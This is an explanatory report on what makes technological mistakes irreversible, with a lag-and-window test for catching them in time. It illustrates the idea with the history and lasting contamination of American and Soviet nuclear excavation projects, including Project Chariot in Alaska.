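# Irreversible technological mistakes, and how to catch an error before it can no longer be undone

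## What makes a technological mistake irreversible?

People make a technological mistake when they choose to build or use a technology and fail to foresee, or misjudge, the harm it will do. Most such mistakes can be repaired, as when a carmaker recalls a faulty car or engineers stiffen a bridge that sways. A mistake is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would be too expensive or too slow to help the people affected. Whether this happens depends on how hard the effects are to reverse and on whether anyone notices the error while stopping would still help. Both issues arise in the plans of the 1950s to 1970s to dig harbours and canals with buried nuclear explosives, a technique engineers called nuclear excavation.

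Whether a mistake in chemical manufacture can be repaired depends partly on how long the chemical lasts. Suppose a factory uses a compound in a coating that turns out to poison wildlife. If the compound's half-life (the time half of it takes to break down) is two days, a ban leaves about a thousandth of it after 20 days, and no new damage follows. If its half-life is five years, a quarter of what was in the environment on the day of the ban is still there ten years later. In *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?*, Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019) made a similar comparison using a simple model of the world's air, surface ocean and soil, with half-lives of 2 and 2,000 days. They let emissions rise for ten years and then fall to zero over the next ten. The concentration of the short-lived chemical rose and fell with emissions. The long-lived one kept building up for more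 than four years after emissions peaked, and some remained many years after the last release. In a second run, with constant and equal emissions of both chemicals into the air, the soil held 84,000 times as much of the long-lived chemical as of the short-lived one after ten years.

The chemicals in the model are hypothetical, but Cousins and colleagues point to the same pattern in polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), industrial chemicals in production since 1929. Some Western governments began to act against them in the late 1970s, but levels in soils, sediments and wildlife have declined especially slowly since.

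### Four conditions under one word

People use "irreversible" for at least four different conditions, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another.

Some losses are physically impossible to reverse, such as the extinction of a species or a death from air pollution. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, a review of the scientific literature, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) call this the "categorical" or "terminal" sense of irreversibility.

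A long-lived pollutant is different because it will eventually disappear. The problem is how long that takes. Buhr and colleagues call this irreversible in a "relative" sense, because the label depends on how long a wait someone considers too long.

A mistake can be physically possible to reverse but too expensive to undo. Chemists know how to destroy PCBs and the fluorinated compounds known as PFAS, usually by burning them at high temperature, and contractors can pump out groundwater and clean it, but all of this takes a great deal of energy. Cousins and colleagues cite a United States Air Force estimate that cleaning its PFAS-contaminated water would cost $2 billion, and a separate estimate that puts the cost of old PCB contamination in the European Union at up to 75.3 billion euros between 1971 and 2018. Even at such prices, clean-up works only at hotspots and can't be extended to the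 oceans.

Social entrenchment differs from the other kinds of irreversibility because the obstacle is people's commitments: the investments, habits and dependent technologies that make a thing hard to change. Officials could fairly easily remove a half-built road through a forest, but they rarely do. Sunstein's (2008) *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* draws on a 1989 opinion by Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, who suspected a deep psychological instinct "not to tear down projects once they are built". Breyer was explaining why a court might halt a project before the agency had studied its effects. A study that arrives after construction may not change anyone's mind, even if the project could still be removed.

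The conditions often occur together. PCBs, for example, persist, are expensive to remove, and remained in much existing equipment long after the bans.

### A matter of degree, and of whose clock

Sunstein doubts that a clear line separates reversible effects from irreversible ones. Developed land can often return to something like its former state, and even a felled forest can regrow, so it is usually more useful to ask how much the return would cost. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) uses the same idea to build a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. An action's place on the scale depends on how long its impacts last, how much it costs to revoke, and how well something else can substitute for what was lost.

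Substitution is the hardest of these variables to judge, because it depends on what people valued in the first place. People who valued a wetland for holding back floods may accept a reservoir that does the same job, but those who valued that particular wetland will consider it irreplaceable. Verbruggen calls the first attitude "functional performance" and the second "strict identity."

Whether damage counts as irreversible also depends on the time horizon. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has changed its definition, and Buhr and colleagues quote both versions. In the glossary of its fifth assessment, a disturbed state was irreversible if natural recovery took substantially longer than the disturbance had taken. In the sixth, it is irreversible if recovery takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest".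 If a spill fouls a lake in a week and the lake needs ten years to clear, the older comparison, taken by itself, would make the damage irreversible, since recovery takes some 500 times as long as the spill. Under the newer definition, a planner who thinks in centuries may call the damage reversible, while a fishing family facing ten years without income may consider it irreversible.

Which time scale we should use is partly an ethical question. Buhr and colleagues report that two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than 100 years from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Long horizons can also mislead. A melted ice sheet may re-form over geological time, but species that die out in the meantime will not return, so calling the melting reversible ignores their loss.

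Ecologists also disagree about when to call a shift from one state to another irreversible. Sometimes a clear lake turns murky at a certain load of fertiliser and clears only when the load drops far below that level, a pattern known as hysteresis. One definition in the review by Buhr and colleagues counts this as irreversible, because reversing the original change is not enough. Another typology reserves the word for cases in which no reduction, however large, restores the old state. A manager who reads "irreversible" in a report needs to know which meaning applies, because a bigger effort is worth funding only under the first. Often the report will not define the term. Buhr and colleagues examined 996 articles in full and found 91 that made substantive use of the terms, of which about a quarter defined them.

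Calling something "irreversible" can also imply a judgement. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the term, and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. In environmental writing the term is usually a warning, whereas in thermodynamics it applies to nearly every real process and implies no criticism.

### Lost flexibility and lost uniqueness

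Sunstein points out that every loss is in some sense irreversible, because time runs one way. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he cannot get those hours back. Caution also causes irreversible losses. If a government delays an Alaskan oil project by five years, the oil is not available when it would have been. A concept that covers every act cannot guide a decision, so people who worry about irreversibility must mean something more specific. Sunstein thinks they mean one of two things.

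One sense of irreversibility is a loss of flexibility. Someone may buy land with gold under it even though mining would cost more than the gold is worth, because ownership lets them mine later if costs fall. An irreversible step removes a choice that later knowledge might have shown to be better. On this view, it makes sense to pay extra to keep the choice open. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this payment as a premium to "freeze the status quo" while information comes in. Economists use quasi-option value to measure what postponing a decision is worth when one expects to learn more.

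The other is the loss of something unique. People who grieve over a vanished species of tiger mean that money is the wrong kind of thing to replace it with, not just that compensation would be expensive. An artificial watercourse, even one that carries the same water, is a poor substitute for a wild river if people valued the river partly for its origin and history. Sunstein cautions that a thing without substitutes need not have infinite value. People trade such things off all the time; parents, for example, take some precautions for their children and skip others.

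Loss of flexibility supports a premium whose size can at least be debated, while loss of uniqueness supports no particular policy and is mainly a reason not to treat what is gone as one more cost. Sunstein finds that the flexibility conception fits climate change best and the uniqueness conception fits extinction. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) also applies both conceptions outside the environment, to the overuse of antibiotics and to avian flu.

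Sunstein argues that irreversibility alone cannot settle the case for caution, because precautions bring irreversible losses of their own. Money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, and a country that gives up coal may turn to nuclear power, which has its own lasting risks. Either choice can also mean losing something unique. One therefore has to compare how likely and how large the losses are on each side. This seems right, though it does not make the two sides equal. Sunstein judges that the irreversible losses from climate change justify the irreversible spending needed to limit it.

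### Errors, prices and catastrophes

Not every irreversible loss is a mistake. A government might flood a valley for a reservoir after counting the farms that will go under and deciding that the water is worth more. The farms are gone for good, but the officials knew they would be. The decision may be unjust, particularly if the farmers had no say in it, but the officials did not overlook the farms. If the valley also held the only population of a certain fish, and nobody had looked, losing the fish would be a mistake. A single project can cause both kinds of loss, but only the mistake could have been caught by learning more.

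Irreversible and catastrophic are also different properties. A permanent change may be trivial or even welcome. Sunstein gives the example of a wisdom tooth, which never grows back and which hardly anyone misses. Conversely, chlorofluorocarbons, once common as refrigerants, thinned the ozone layer, damaging it on a planetary scale, but the layer is recovering over decades now that governments have phased the chemicals out. People harmed by the extra ultraviolet light in the meantime may not recover, so reversibility again depends on whose timescale we use. Permanence matters mostly as a multiplier of harm. American courts take much the same approach when someone asks for an emergency order to stop a project, requiring the harm to be both irreparable and serious.

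### Two lags and a window

Whether a mistake can be caught depends on time as well as on the kind of damage. The following test, which is original to this report, uses three quantities.

- The *recognition lag* is the time from first use of a technology until people generally recognise its harm.
- The *withdrawal lag* is the time from that recognition until the harmful use stops.
- The *correction window* is the time from first use during which stopping would still prevent irreversible harm.

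A mistake can be caught in time only if

recognition lag + withdrawal lag < correction window.

In a hypothetical town, factories start using a degreaser that does not break down underground, and 4 tonnes of it leak into the soil each year. Once 100 tonnes have leaked, the town's only aquifer is certain to become undrinkable for centuries, so the correction window is 25 years. Chemists need 20 years to establish that the degreaser is harmful and building up. Lawsuits, exemptions and the search for a substitute take another 10. Use stops after 30 years, five years too late, with 120 tonnes in the ground.

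Any one of three changes would have saved the aquifer.

| Case | Recognition lag | Withdrawal lag | Sum | Correction window | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 20 years | 10 years | 30 years | 25 years | No |
| Test wells from the start | 12 years | 10 years | 22 years | 25 years | Yes |
| A substitute kept ready | 20 years | 4 years | 24 years | 25 years | Yes |
| Half the leakage | 20 years | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years | Yes |

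In the last row, nobody learns anything sooner or acts any faster, but the factories leak only 2 tonnes a year. The dangerous total is therefore 50 years away, which gives the town more than enough time to respond.

The window closes at the last moment when stopping would still help, which can come well before any visible damage. If the degreaser takes six years to seep down to the wells, the water becomes undrinkable only in year 31, so the townspeople could have pointed to drinkable water throughout the dispute. Similarly, the long-lived chemical in the model by Cousins and colleagues can keep building up after emissions have begun to fall.

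In real cases, the length of the window depends on which harm is considered. A drug that injures its first patients leaves no time to protect them, but there may be years to protect everyone else. Many harms also worsen gradually, with no sharp threshold like the 100 tonnes. People seldom know how long the window is until it has closed, so the test is better at showing which of the three quantities an institution could have changed than at predicting the outcome.

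MacLeod, Breitholtz and colleagues (2014) use a related set of conditions in *Identifying chemicals that are Planetary Boundary threats*. They define a chemical as an unknown threat to the planet if it disrupts a vital Earth system process in a way nobody yet knows of, if the disruption is discovered only once it is global, and if it is not readily reversible. These conditions cover late recognition and poor reversibility but leave out the time that withdrawal takes, which made up a third of the delay in the invented town. The researchers regard the search for unknown effects as the hardest part, and they recommend ranking chemicals by how the environment becomes exposed to them, as well as monitoring the Earth system processes themselves. Exposure is easier to judge in advance because a chemist can often estimate a compound's half-life before anyone knows what the compound does, and a long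 half-life is a reason to expect that stopping late will not help much.

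## What was nuclear excavation, and what did it leave where it was tried?

Before anyone seriously planned to dig with nuclear explosives, physicists knew that the debris was dangerous and roughly how long it would last. In 1950 Frederick Reines, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, considered whether nuclear explosives could cut canals or help miners. He expected the radioactivity to keep such uses "extremely limited in scope". *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1996) describes how that judgement gave way over the next seven years. It is an insider's history, since Nordyke worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, where much of the American enthusiasm for the idea began.

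The hydrogen bomb weakened Reines's objection. It gets most of its energy by fusing light atoms, which are cheap and leave almost no long-lived waste, although it still needs a small fission bomb as a trigger. Designers could hope to cut both cost and radioactivity about tenfold for the same yield (the energy of the explosion, measured in kilotons, or thousands of tons of TNT). Politics also helped. In December 1953 President Eisenhower promised the United Nations, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech, that the United States would put atomic energy to constructive use. In 1956 Egypt nationalised and closed the Suez Canal. According to Pell's *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives?* (2023), the crisis led Harold Brown, a Livermore physicist, to wonder whether nuclear explosives could dig a canal somewhere else. The laboratory calculated that 520 explosions could cut a canal about 260 kilometres long through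 Israel's Negev desert. Distillations' *We're Going to Work Miracles* (2024), a magazine history of the American programme, treats this as more a thought experiment than a plan.

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built American nuclear weapons and promoted civilian uses of nuclear energy, founded Project Plowshare. That autumn it fired Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton weapons test 274 metres under a mesa in Nevada, and no radiation escaped. The result persuaded many at Livermore that they could manage fallout. Edward Teller, often called the father of the hydrogen bomb, became Plowshare's best-known advocate. In 1959 an Alaskan newspaper quoted him as saying, "If your mountain is not in the right place ..."

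The economic case for nuclear excavation was that a much larger explosive cost only slightly more, whereas in ordinary digging every extra cubic metre adds to the cost. In *Summary of Nuclear-Excavation Applications*, Toman projected a charge of about $500,000 for a 200-kiloton explosive and $600,000 for one of 2,000 kilotons. A crater's width and depth grow roughly with the yield raised to the power 1/3.4, so ten times the yield makes a crater almost twice as wide and twice as deep, with more than seven times the volume, for a fifth more in explosives. Speed was the other attraction, since a row of charges could open a harbour in seconds once crews had drilled the holes. Soviet planners later expected nuclear explosives to cut the cost of one canal to between a half and a third. Such estimates largely left out what a site might cost afterwards.

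### How a buried explosion digs

A crew drills a shaft, lowers the nuclear explosive and plugs the shaft above it with fill, called stemming. The explosion vaporises and melts the nearest rock, and the hot gas pushes the rest outwards to form a cavity. A shock wave runs ahead to the surface, where it reflects and shakes the upper layers loose. If the charge is shallow enough, the gas then lifts the loosened ground into a dome, which bursts and throws rock aside. Wet rock adds steam, which strengthens the push. Some of the rock falls back into the hole, and some piles up around it as a raised rim.

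How deep to bury the charge is the main choice. To compare explosions of different sizes, engineers use the scaled depth:

scaled depth = actual depth ÷ (yield in kilotons)^(1/3.4).

A 140-kiloton charge at 178 metres has a scaled depth of 178 ÷ 4.28, or about 42 metres. In hard, dry rock, craters are widest at scaled depths close to this. At about twice this scaled depth, the ground may only bulge and settle into a mound. An even deeper explosion leaves the surface intact at first, but the cavity may collapse later, and in loose ground the collapse can spread upward and leave a shallow bowl.

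Depth also affects how much radioactivity escapes. An explosion that throws out rock to make a crater has to release some, because gas escapes through the same opening. In two Soviet explosions in 1965, 20% of the radioactivity escaped at a scaled depth of 42 metres and 3.5% at 47 metres. Depth may not explain the whole difference, because Nordyke thinks waterlogged rock raised the first figure.

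Designers could also make the explosive cleaner. The AEC ran nine tests between 1963 and 1970 on explosives that got very little of their yield from fission. Reducing fission reduces fission products such as caesium-137 and strontium-90, which both have half-lives of about 30 years. It does much less to reduce radioactive cobalt-60, which forms when neutrons from fusion hit ordinary metal in the casing and the soil, or tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that becomes part of water and moves with it.

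To make a ditch, engineers set several charges in a line and fire them together. If the spacing is right, the craters merge into a trough with fairly smooth sides. Placing the charges closer together makes the trough wider and deeper than a single crater, by 25 to 40% in Toman's estimate. A single charge would need two to three times the yield to match it. The closer charges must also be buried deeper, or much of this gain is lost. Toman acknowledged that no test of a nuclear row had yet established the spacing and depth needed for a given gain, and that there were too few tests even with the chemical explosives used as models.

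### What surprised the American designers

Plowshare's first explosion, Gnome, was meant to test whether engineers could recover heat and useful isotopes from a sealed cavity, not to excavate. The AEC set off the device, of about 3 kilotons, 361 metres down in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico, on 10 December 1961, with invited reporters and foreign guests watching. Within minutes radioactive steam came out of the access shaft. Officials closed the exit road for a time and washed down the cars. Distillations attributes the release to water trapped in the salt, which flashed to steam and broke through a tunnel designed to seal itself, while Nordyke mentions only a leak in the stemming. Nordyke also counts the test as a technical success, and it was one as a source of data on explosions in salt.

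Sedan was the first real excavation test. On 6 July 1962 the AEC fired 104 kilotons at a depth of 194 metres in the dry, loose sediment of the Nevada Test Site. The crater was about 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep, large enough to make digging harbours this way seem practical. The designers had expected the ground to trap most of the radioactivity, but two dust plumes rose and the wind carried detectable fallout as far as South Dakota and Illinois. Iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, turned up in milk in Utah. State officials said they would take contaminated food off the market and bill the AEC.

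Two smaller shots show how unreliable the scaling rule could be. Sulky (0.09 kilotons, December 1964) and Palanquin (4.3 kilotons, April 1965) were meant to test deep burial in hard rock. Their scaled depths, calculated from the yields and depths Nordyke lists, were almost equal, at about 55 and 56 metres. Sulky raised a mound of broken rock, but Palanquin blew out an unexpected crater. Pell reports that Palanquin's debris rose some 2,500 metres, gave higher radiation readings than predicted and nearly drifted into Canada.

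The 1968 tests went better. Cabriolet, 2.2 kilotons in hard, dry rock, and Schooner, 30 kilotons in wetter rock, gave better results than planners had expected. They had been relying on one small explosion in dry basalt, and the new craters, from charges buried slightly less deep, led them to expect craters about 7% wider and 12% deeper from a given yield. By the scaling rule, a canal of a given width would then need about a fifth less yield. Buggy, five charges of 1.1 kilotons each set 46 metres apart, was the first test of a row of nuclear charges. Its designers had added up the speeds that neighbouring charges would give to the ground between them. Toman says that the method worked, and Buggy seems to have surprised its designers less than any of the other shots did.

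Plowshare then put more of its effort into natural gas. It tried to shatter tight rock deep underground so that gas would flow out, and in all three attempts the explosion itself stayed contained.

- Gasbuggy (29 kilotons, New Mexico, 1967) was expected to make about seven times as much gas recoverable as ordinary methods. Livermore had warned beforehand that tritium might make the gas unfit for unrestricted use, and it did. The share of hydrocarbons in the gas also fell sharply.
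- Rulison (40 kilotons, Colorado, 1969) produced nearly six years' worth of the area's usual output in one month. The AEC would not let the company sell it, and the company's costs came to nearly double the original estimate.
- Rio Blanco (three 33-kiloton charges in one well, Colorado, 1973) was supposed to open a single tall cavity. It made separate ones, and strontium-90 in the gas ended any hope of a sale.

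Nordyke put the predicted doses from this gas at under 1% of natural background, but customers didn't want radioactive gas in any amount. By 1974 the gas tests had cost about $82 million, and Distillations cites an estimate that 25 years of production would have earned back only 15 to 40% of the investment. Plowshare closed in 1977 after 27 tests, without having dug a usable harbour or canal.

### The Soviet programme

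The Soviet Union started later but ran a larger program. *The Soviet program for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions* (Nordyke 1998, journal version) lists 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988, most of them between 2 and 20 kilotons; other lists give 124. Only ten were for excavation. Soviet engineers used 39 to send seismic waves through the Earth's crust in search of minerals, oil and gas, 25 to hollow out storage cavities in salt, and others to put out burning gas wells.

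The first Soviet excavation shot, Chagan, was also the largest. On 15 January 1965 the Soviet ministry responsible for nuclear weapons exploded a 140-kiloton device in the dry bed of the Chagan river, at the edge of the Semipalatinsk weapons test site in Kazakhstan. The crater was 408 metres wide and 100 metres deep, and its rim dammed the river as planned. Bulldozers cut a channel, and the spring melt filled the crater with 6.4 million cubic metres of water, and another 10 million collected behind the rim. Efim Slavsky, the minister who had ordered the shot, was reportedly the first to swim in the lake. Radioactivity from Chagan reached Japan, raising a question about compliance with the new test ban treaty. Soviet officials spoke of building more than 50 such reservoirs in dry regions, but they built none after a smaller crater at Sary-Uzen that October. Three later shots did test whether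 a collapsing cavity could leave a usable basin.

Soviet planners' larger ambition was a canal to carry water from the Pechora, which flows north to the Arctic, into the Kama, the Volga and finally the shrinking Caspian Sea. Nuclear explosives were to dig 65 of its 112 kilometres, and planners spoke of using several hundred charges. A 1968 trial in Kazakhstan, with a row of three 0.24-kiloton charges, left a trench 20 to 30% narrower than expected. The Taiga test took place on the canal route itself in early 1971. It used three 15-kiloton charges, placed 165 metres apart and 127 metres deep in waterlogged sediment. The resulting trough was 700 metres long and 340 metres wide, almost 50% larger than predicted, but only 10 to 15 metres deep because the wet walls had slid in until they sloped at 8 to 10 degrees. Nordyke concludes that the method was probably unsuitable for the southern part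 of the route. Soviet scientists presented the results in 1975 together with plans to go ahead. The government largely dropped the canal in the mid-1980s, after academics and officials objected that moving so much Arctic water might harm the climate and rivers.

The last two excavation shots were attempts to build dams. In October 1974 engineers fired Crystal, 1.7 kilotons at 98 metres, near Udachny in Yakutia, to hold back waste from a diamond mine. The ground rose 60 metres and settled into a dome about 10 metres high. According to Nordyke's Russian sources, the dome held and only gases escaped through cracks, but The Moscow Times' *The Soviets Conducted Dozens of 'Peaceful' Nuclear Explosions* (2025) reports a radioactive cloud that spread over several kilometres. The second attempt, Lazurite, followed in December.

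### Accidents in shots meant to stay sealed

Some of the lasting contamination came from explosions that were not meant to break the surface. Globus-1, a small seismic shot in European Russia in September 1971, leaked radioactive gas through the hole the crew had used to lower the explosive. Nordyke calls the leak minor and reports radiation levels at or near background after a clean-up, but these figures come largely from publications linked to the Russian atomic ministry, which succeeded the body that ran the programme.

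Kraton-3 was far worse. On 24 August 1978, also for seismic sounding, a crew exploded a 22-kiloton nuclear device 577 metres down in the permafrost of Yakutia. Drilling or plugging the hole had melted some of the frozen ground around it, so the seal failed, and steam and radioactive gas shot out over the workers' camp. About 2% of the total radioactivity escaped, according to *Radioecological Situation within the Area of Pacific Underground Nuclear Explosion "Kraton-3"* (Artamonova, 2012). The release killed a strip of larch forest 3.6 kilometres long. In 1981 a team buried contaminated soil and machinery in a pit beside the hole, but nobody supervised the site for about a decade afterwards. Geologists who found the radioactive caesium in 1984 did not know its source, and no one followed up the find. The workers under the cloud knew of the accident almost immediately. Local people learned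 of it about 15 years later, an activist from the region told The Moscow Times.

The storage cavities failed more slowly. Between 1980 and 1984 Soviet engineers made 15 of them in salt near Astrakhan, at the north end of the Caspian Sea. From 1987 they noticed that six empty cavities were shrinking by up to 40% of their volume. Five of these cracked and filled with water, which turned into radioactive brine. The engineers sealed the holes. According to official reports, no brine has reached the surface, though Nordyke also cites a published claim that radioactive springs have appeared.

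Water contributed to most of these surprises. It may have burst Gnome's tunnel, it helped Chagan to vent, it brought down the walls at Taiga, and it flooded the cavities at Astrakhan. At Kraton-3 it was in the ground as ice. American engineers had learned most of what they knew in the dry ground of Nevada. Toman considered wet rock an advantage because he estimated that stronger steam would make craters 10 to 15% larger at high yields. Taiga did produce a larger crater in wet ground, but ships could not have used it. The ground there was loose sediment rather than rock, so the result does not refute Toman's estimate, but it does show that engineers could predict the blast correctly without predicting whether the walls would stand.

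### What faded and what remains

Direct radiation has fallen greatly. The table gives levels in microsieverts per hour, converted from the figures of Nordyke, Artamonova, The Moscow Times and the 2012 survey described below, counting 100 microroentgens as one microsievert. Natural background is mostly between 0.05 and 0.2.

| Place | Soon after the explosion | Early 1990s | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
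| Chagan, crater rim | 200,000–300,000 (several days) | 26 | – |
| Sary-Uzen, crater rim | 20,000–30,000 (five days) | 0.5 | – |
| Taiga, crater rim | 500,000–2,000,000 (one hour) | 0.4–2, hot spots up to 10 | – |
| Crystal, dome | – | 0.15–0.3, peak 1.1 | 0.04–0.07 (2012, under rock) |
| Kraton-3, near the hole and in the dead forest | – | 10 beside the hole | 0.3–1.3 (2008), one spot about 4; 0.5–1.4 at some points (2023) |

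A day on Chagan's rim in that first week would have given a dose that kills most people without treatment. Some thirty years later, the dose rate was about 10,000 times lower. Nordyke attributes most of the early dose to cobalt-60, which has a half-life of 5.26 years. But cobalt-60 would have decayed only about 45-fold in that time, so shorter-lived substances must have contributed much of the early dose. Radioactive decay caused this drop without human intervention. It also cleared the iodine-131 from Utah's milk, since iodine-131 halves every eight days and almost none is left after three months. By then, the children who drank the milk had already received a dose that no later measure could reverse.

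By 2009, decay had removed about 94% of the radioactivity present at Kraton-3 a year after the explosion. The rest decays more slowly, and some of it moves. In a hollow at the edge of the dead forest, forest litter sampled in 2003 contained 37% more strontium-90 than litter sampled in 2001. Artamonova attributes the increase to running water, which keeps carrying strontium-90 down from the slopes above. In the dataset *137Cs and 90Sr depositions, and 137Cs/90Sr ratios of samples*, strontium-90 on the ground at the site ranged from 20 to 15,000 kilobecquerels per square metre in 2001 and 2002, compared with 0.44 on clean plots nearby. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.

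Artamonova also found tritium at 13 times the local background in a stream below the forest, and concluded from the water samples as a whole that a significant amount of radioactivity is reaching the surface from the explosion cavity itself. If so, some of the 98% that stayed underground in 1978, and was supposed to be safe there, is still escaping. No one has a practical way to remove what is down there.

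It is unclear where the contamination at Chagan comes from. In the 1990s the crater lake held only about 11 becquerels of radioactivity per litre, and herders used it to water cattle. But *Tritium contamination and hydrological transport in the Shagan River*, a study published in 2025, reports 300,000 to 350,000 becquerels of tritium per kilogram of water in the five kilometres of river below the lake, at least 60,000 times the usual level in surface water. The level falls to between 100 and 200 becquerels per kilogram by the time the river joins the Irtysh. The military set off about a hundred other nuclear explosions in the same area, which makes it hard to tell whether the crater is to blame. Nearly sixty years after the Chagan explosion, Aktayev, Subbotin and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of geological and lithological features*, set out to find whether the lake contaminates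 the groundwater or the groundwater contaminates the lake.

Covering a site helps, within limits. The mining company Alrosa buried Crystal under rock in 2006, and *Modern Radioecological Situation at the Site of the Peaceful Underground Nuclear Explosion* (Artamonova, Bondareva and colleagues, 2023) reports dose rates in 2012 no higher than background. But a cover only shields people from what lies beneath it. *Modern state of the undeveloped near-surface disposal of special radioactive wastes* (Artamonova and Shein, 2025) treats the site as a waste repository, though nobody built it as one, and examines it using electrical and magnetic surveys and a study of the runoff. At Taiga no one has cleaned or covered the contaminated ground. A young forest grows on the soil that the explosion threw out, and that soil contains glassy particles with americium-241, which has a half-life of 432 years.

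The damage at these sites includes several of the kinds of irreversibility set out earlier. The craters are permanent but do little harm by themselves. Cobalt-60 mostly decays within decades. Caesium and strontium take about 300 years to fall to a thousandth of their original level, so the contamination is irreversible for anyone who hunts or gathers food there now. Artamonova reports plutonium in the Kraton-3 hollow at thousands of becquerels per kilogram, and plutonium's main isotope has a half-life of 24,000 years. Workers could dig up the worst patches of soil at some expense, but they could not remove the contents of a cavity half a kilometre down. The only remedy there is to keep people away and test the water for centuries.

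The United States does this at its three gas sites, which the Department of Energy still monitors. Russia's arrangement is much weaker. The Moscow Times reports that most of the potentially dangerous sites have no owner. Andrei Ozharovsky, a nuclear physicist and antinuclear campaigner who took the 2023 readings at Kraton-3, asked the newspaper why a visitor from the Moscow region had to find the contamination. Some people in Yakutia blame the explosions for cancers. No one has officially established a link or done the comprehensive study that could confirm or rule one out.

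## Why was the nuclear harbour in Alaska never blasted?

Once a nuclear charge goes off, there is almost no time to correct a mistake, so people have to catch errors in the plan beforehand. They did so with Project Chariot, the 1958–1962 plan to blast a harbour out of the coast of north-western Alaska.

In November 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked Livermore to find a site where it could develop nuclear excavation. The AEC's *Plowshare Program Fact Sheet* (1962) lists four criteria: the site had to be in the United States, allow people and wildlife to be protected, suit the experiment geologically and, if possible, have some long-term use. By the following summer, the mouth of Ogotoruk Creek, near Cape Thompson on the Chukchi Sea, had been chosen. The nearest villages were Point Hope, about 50 kilometres away with 324 inhabitants, and Kivalina, about 65 kilometres away with 142.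 Only one other village, Noatak, lay within 100 miles (160 kilometres).

The first design was for a commercial port that would give ships access to mineral deposits. Livermore promoted coal as the cargo, although the sea there was frozen about nine months a year and the coal lay on the far side of a mountain range. Surveys in the summer of 1958 raised "substantial doubt" that anyone could exploit the deposits commercially, even with a harbour. The AEC kept the site anyway and redefined the project as an experiment.

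| Design | Charges, fired together | Total yield | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | two of 1,000 kilotons, two of 200 | 2,400 kilotons | Commercial harbour |
| Spring 1959 | two of 200 kilotons, three of 20 | 460 kilotons | Excavation experiment |
| By August 1962 | one of 200 kilotons, four of 20 in a row | 280 kilotons | Experiment, above all with a row of charges |

In the last design, the large charge would have made a basin about 550 metres across, and the row of charges would have made a channel 580 metres long leading into it. The AEC expected about 3% of the radioactivity to escape. By the scaling rule given earlier, both sets of charges had a scaled depth of about 51 metres, almost the same as Sedan, the Nevada test whose fallout surprised its designers. The historian Scott Kaufman told Popular Science (*When the U.S. almost nuked Alaska*) that planners wanted both the harbour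 itself and data for larger Plowshare projects.

### What Alaskans heard

On 14 July 1958 Teller flew to Juneau to promote the harbour. According to a book passage quoted by Appell (2012), he assured listeners, "We have learned to use these powers with safety," and said that villagers would leave for a while and return happily. That September the federal land office published a notice that the AEC wanted about 40 square miles of public land. The figure was corrected to about 1,600 square miles almost eight months later.

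In his history of the project, *The Firecracker Boys* (1994), the oral historian Dan O'Neill found a similar gap between public and private statements about fallout. The AEC publicly stressed that winds would carry radioactivity out to sea, but privately it wanted to study how fallout spread over land.

Many Alaskans welcomed the plan. Congress had just voted to make Alaska a state, and the Fairbanks Daily News-Miner wrote that a huge nuclear blast would be "a fitting overture to the new era". According to the University of Alaska's *Look before detonating nukes*, the university accepted a $107,000 AEC contract in 1959 to study the project's environmental effects and gave Teller an honorary doctorate the same year.

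### What the biologists measured

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had no experience of nuclear tests in such an environment, and scientists knew little about the area. In February 1959 it appointed a committee on environmental studies, chaired by John Wolfe, a member of its staff. Over the next three years researchers carried out more than 40 studies of the weather, rocks, plants, animals, sea and people around Cape Thompson. The AEC claimed that this was the most comprehensive baseline study yet attempted, and federal law would not require environmental impact statements for another decade. But the AEC had chosen the site before the studies began, and it asked the committee for a preliminary statement in January 1960, after only one summer of fieldwork. The AEC published the full results in 1966 as *Environment of Cape Thompson region, Alaska*. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Decades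 After Project Chariot, Researchers Revisit Cape Thompson's Lagoons* describes how biologists returned to the area's lagoons in 2018 to see what had changed.

*Ogotoruk Creek Botanical Investigations* (Viereck, Johnson and Melchior, 1960) describes a first summer spent listing plants, mosses and lichens and mapping the vegetation. The lichens turned out to matter most. That same summer, a team from the Hanford nuclear laboratory in Washington State found that they contained high levels of radioactivity from weapons tests elsewhere in the world.

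A lichen has no roots. It takes its water and nutrients from the air, so the fallout it catches does not mix with minerals in the soil. Caribou eat lichens in winter, and caesium-137 and strontium-90 from the lichens build up in their meat and bones. People then eat the caribou. Viereck (1964), in *Radioactivity Report*, collected measurements for each step:

- **Ground.** By July 1960 northern Alaska had received less than half as much fallout per square mile as the central United States.
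- **Lichens.** At Cape Thompson they held four to eight times as much caesium-137 as sedges and willow leaves. Across all the northern samples, Viereck put the concentration of caesium and strontium at 10 to 100 times that in most other plants.
- **Caribou.** Their meat had 3 to 300 times as much caesium-137 as beef.
- **People.** In the summer of 1962 Hanford staff measured the caesium-137 in the bodies of most residents of five Alaskan settlements. The table gives their results for adults in nanocuries. One nanocurie is 37 becquerels.

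| Settlement | Adults measured | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Hope | 107 | 17 | 119 |
| Diomede | 8 | 22 | 35 |
| Barrow | 259 | 52 | 166 |
| Kotzebue | 132 | 138 | 518 |
| Anaktuvuk Pass | 52 | 421 | 790 |

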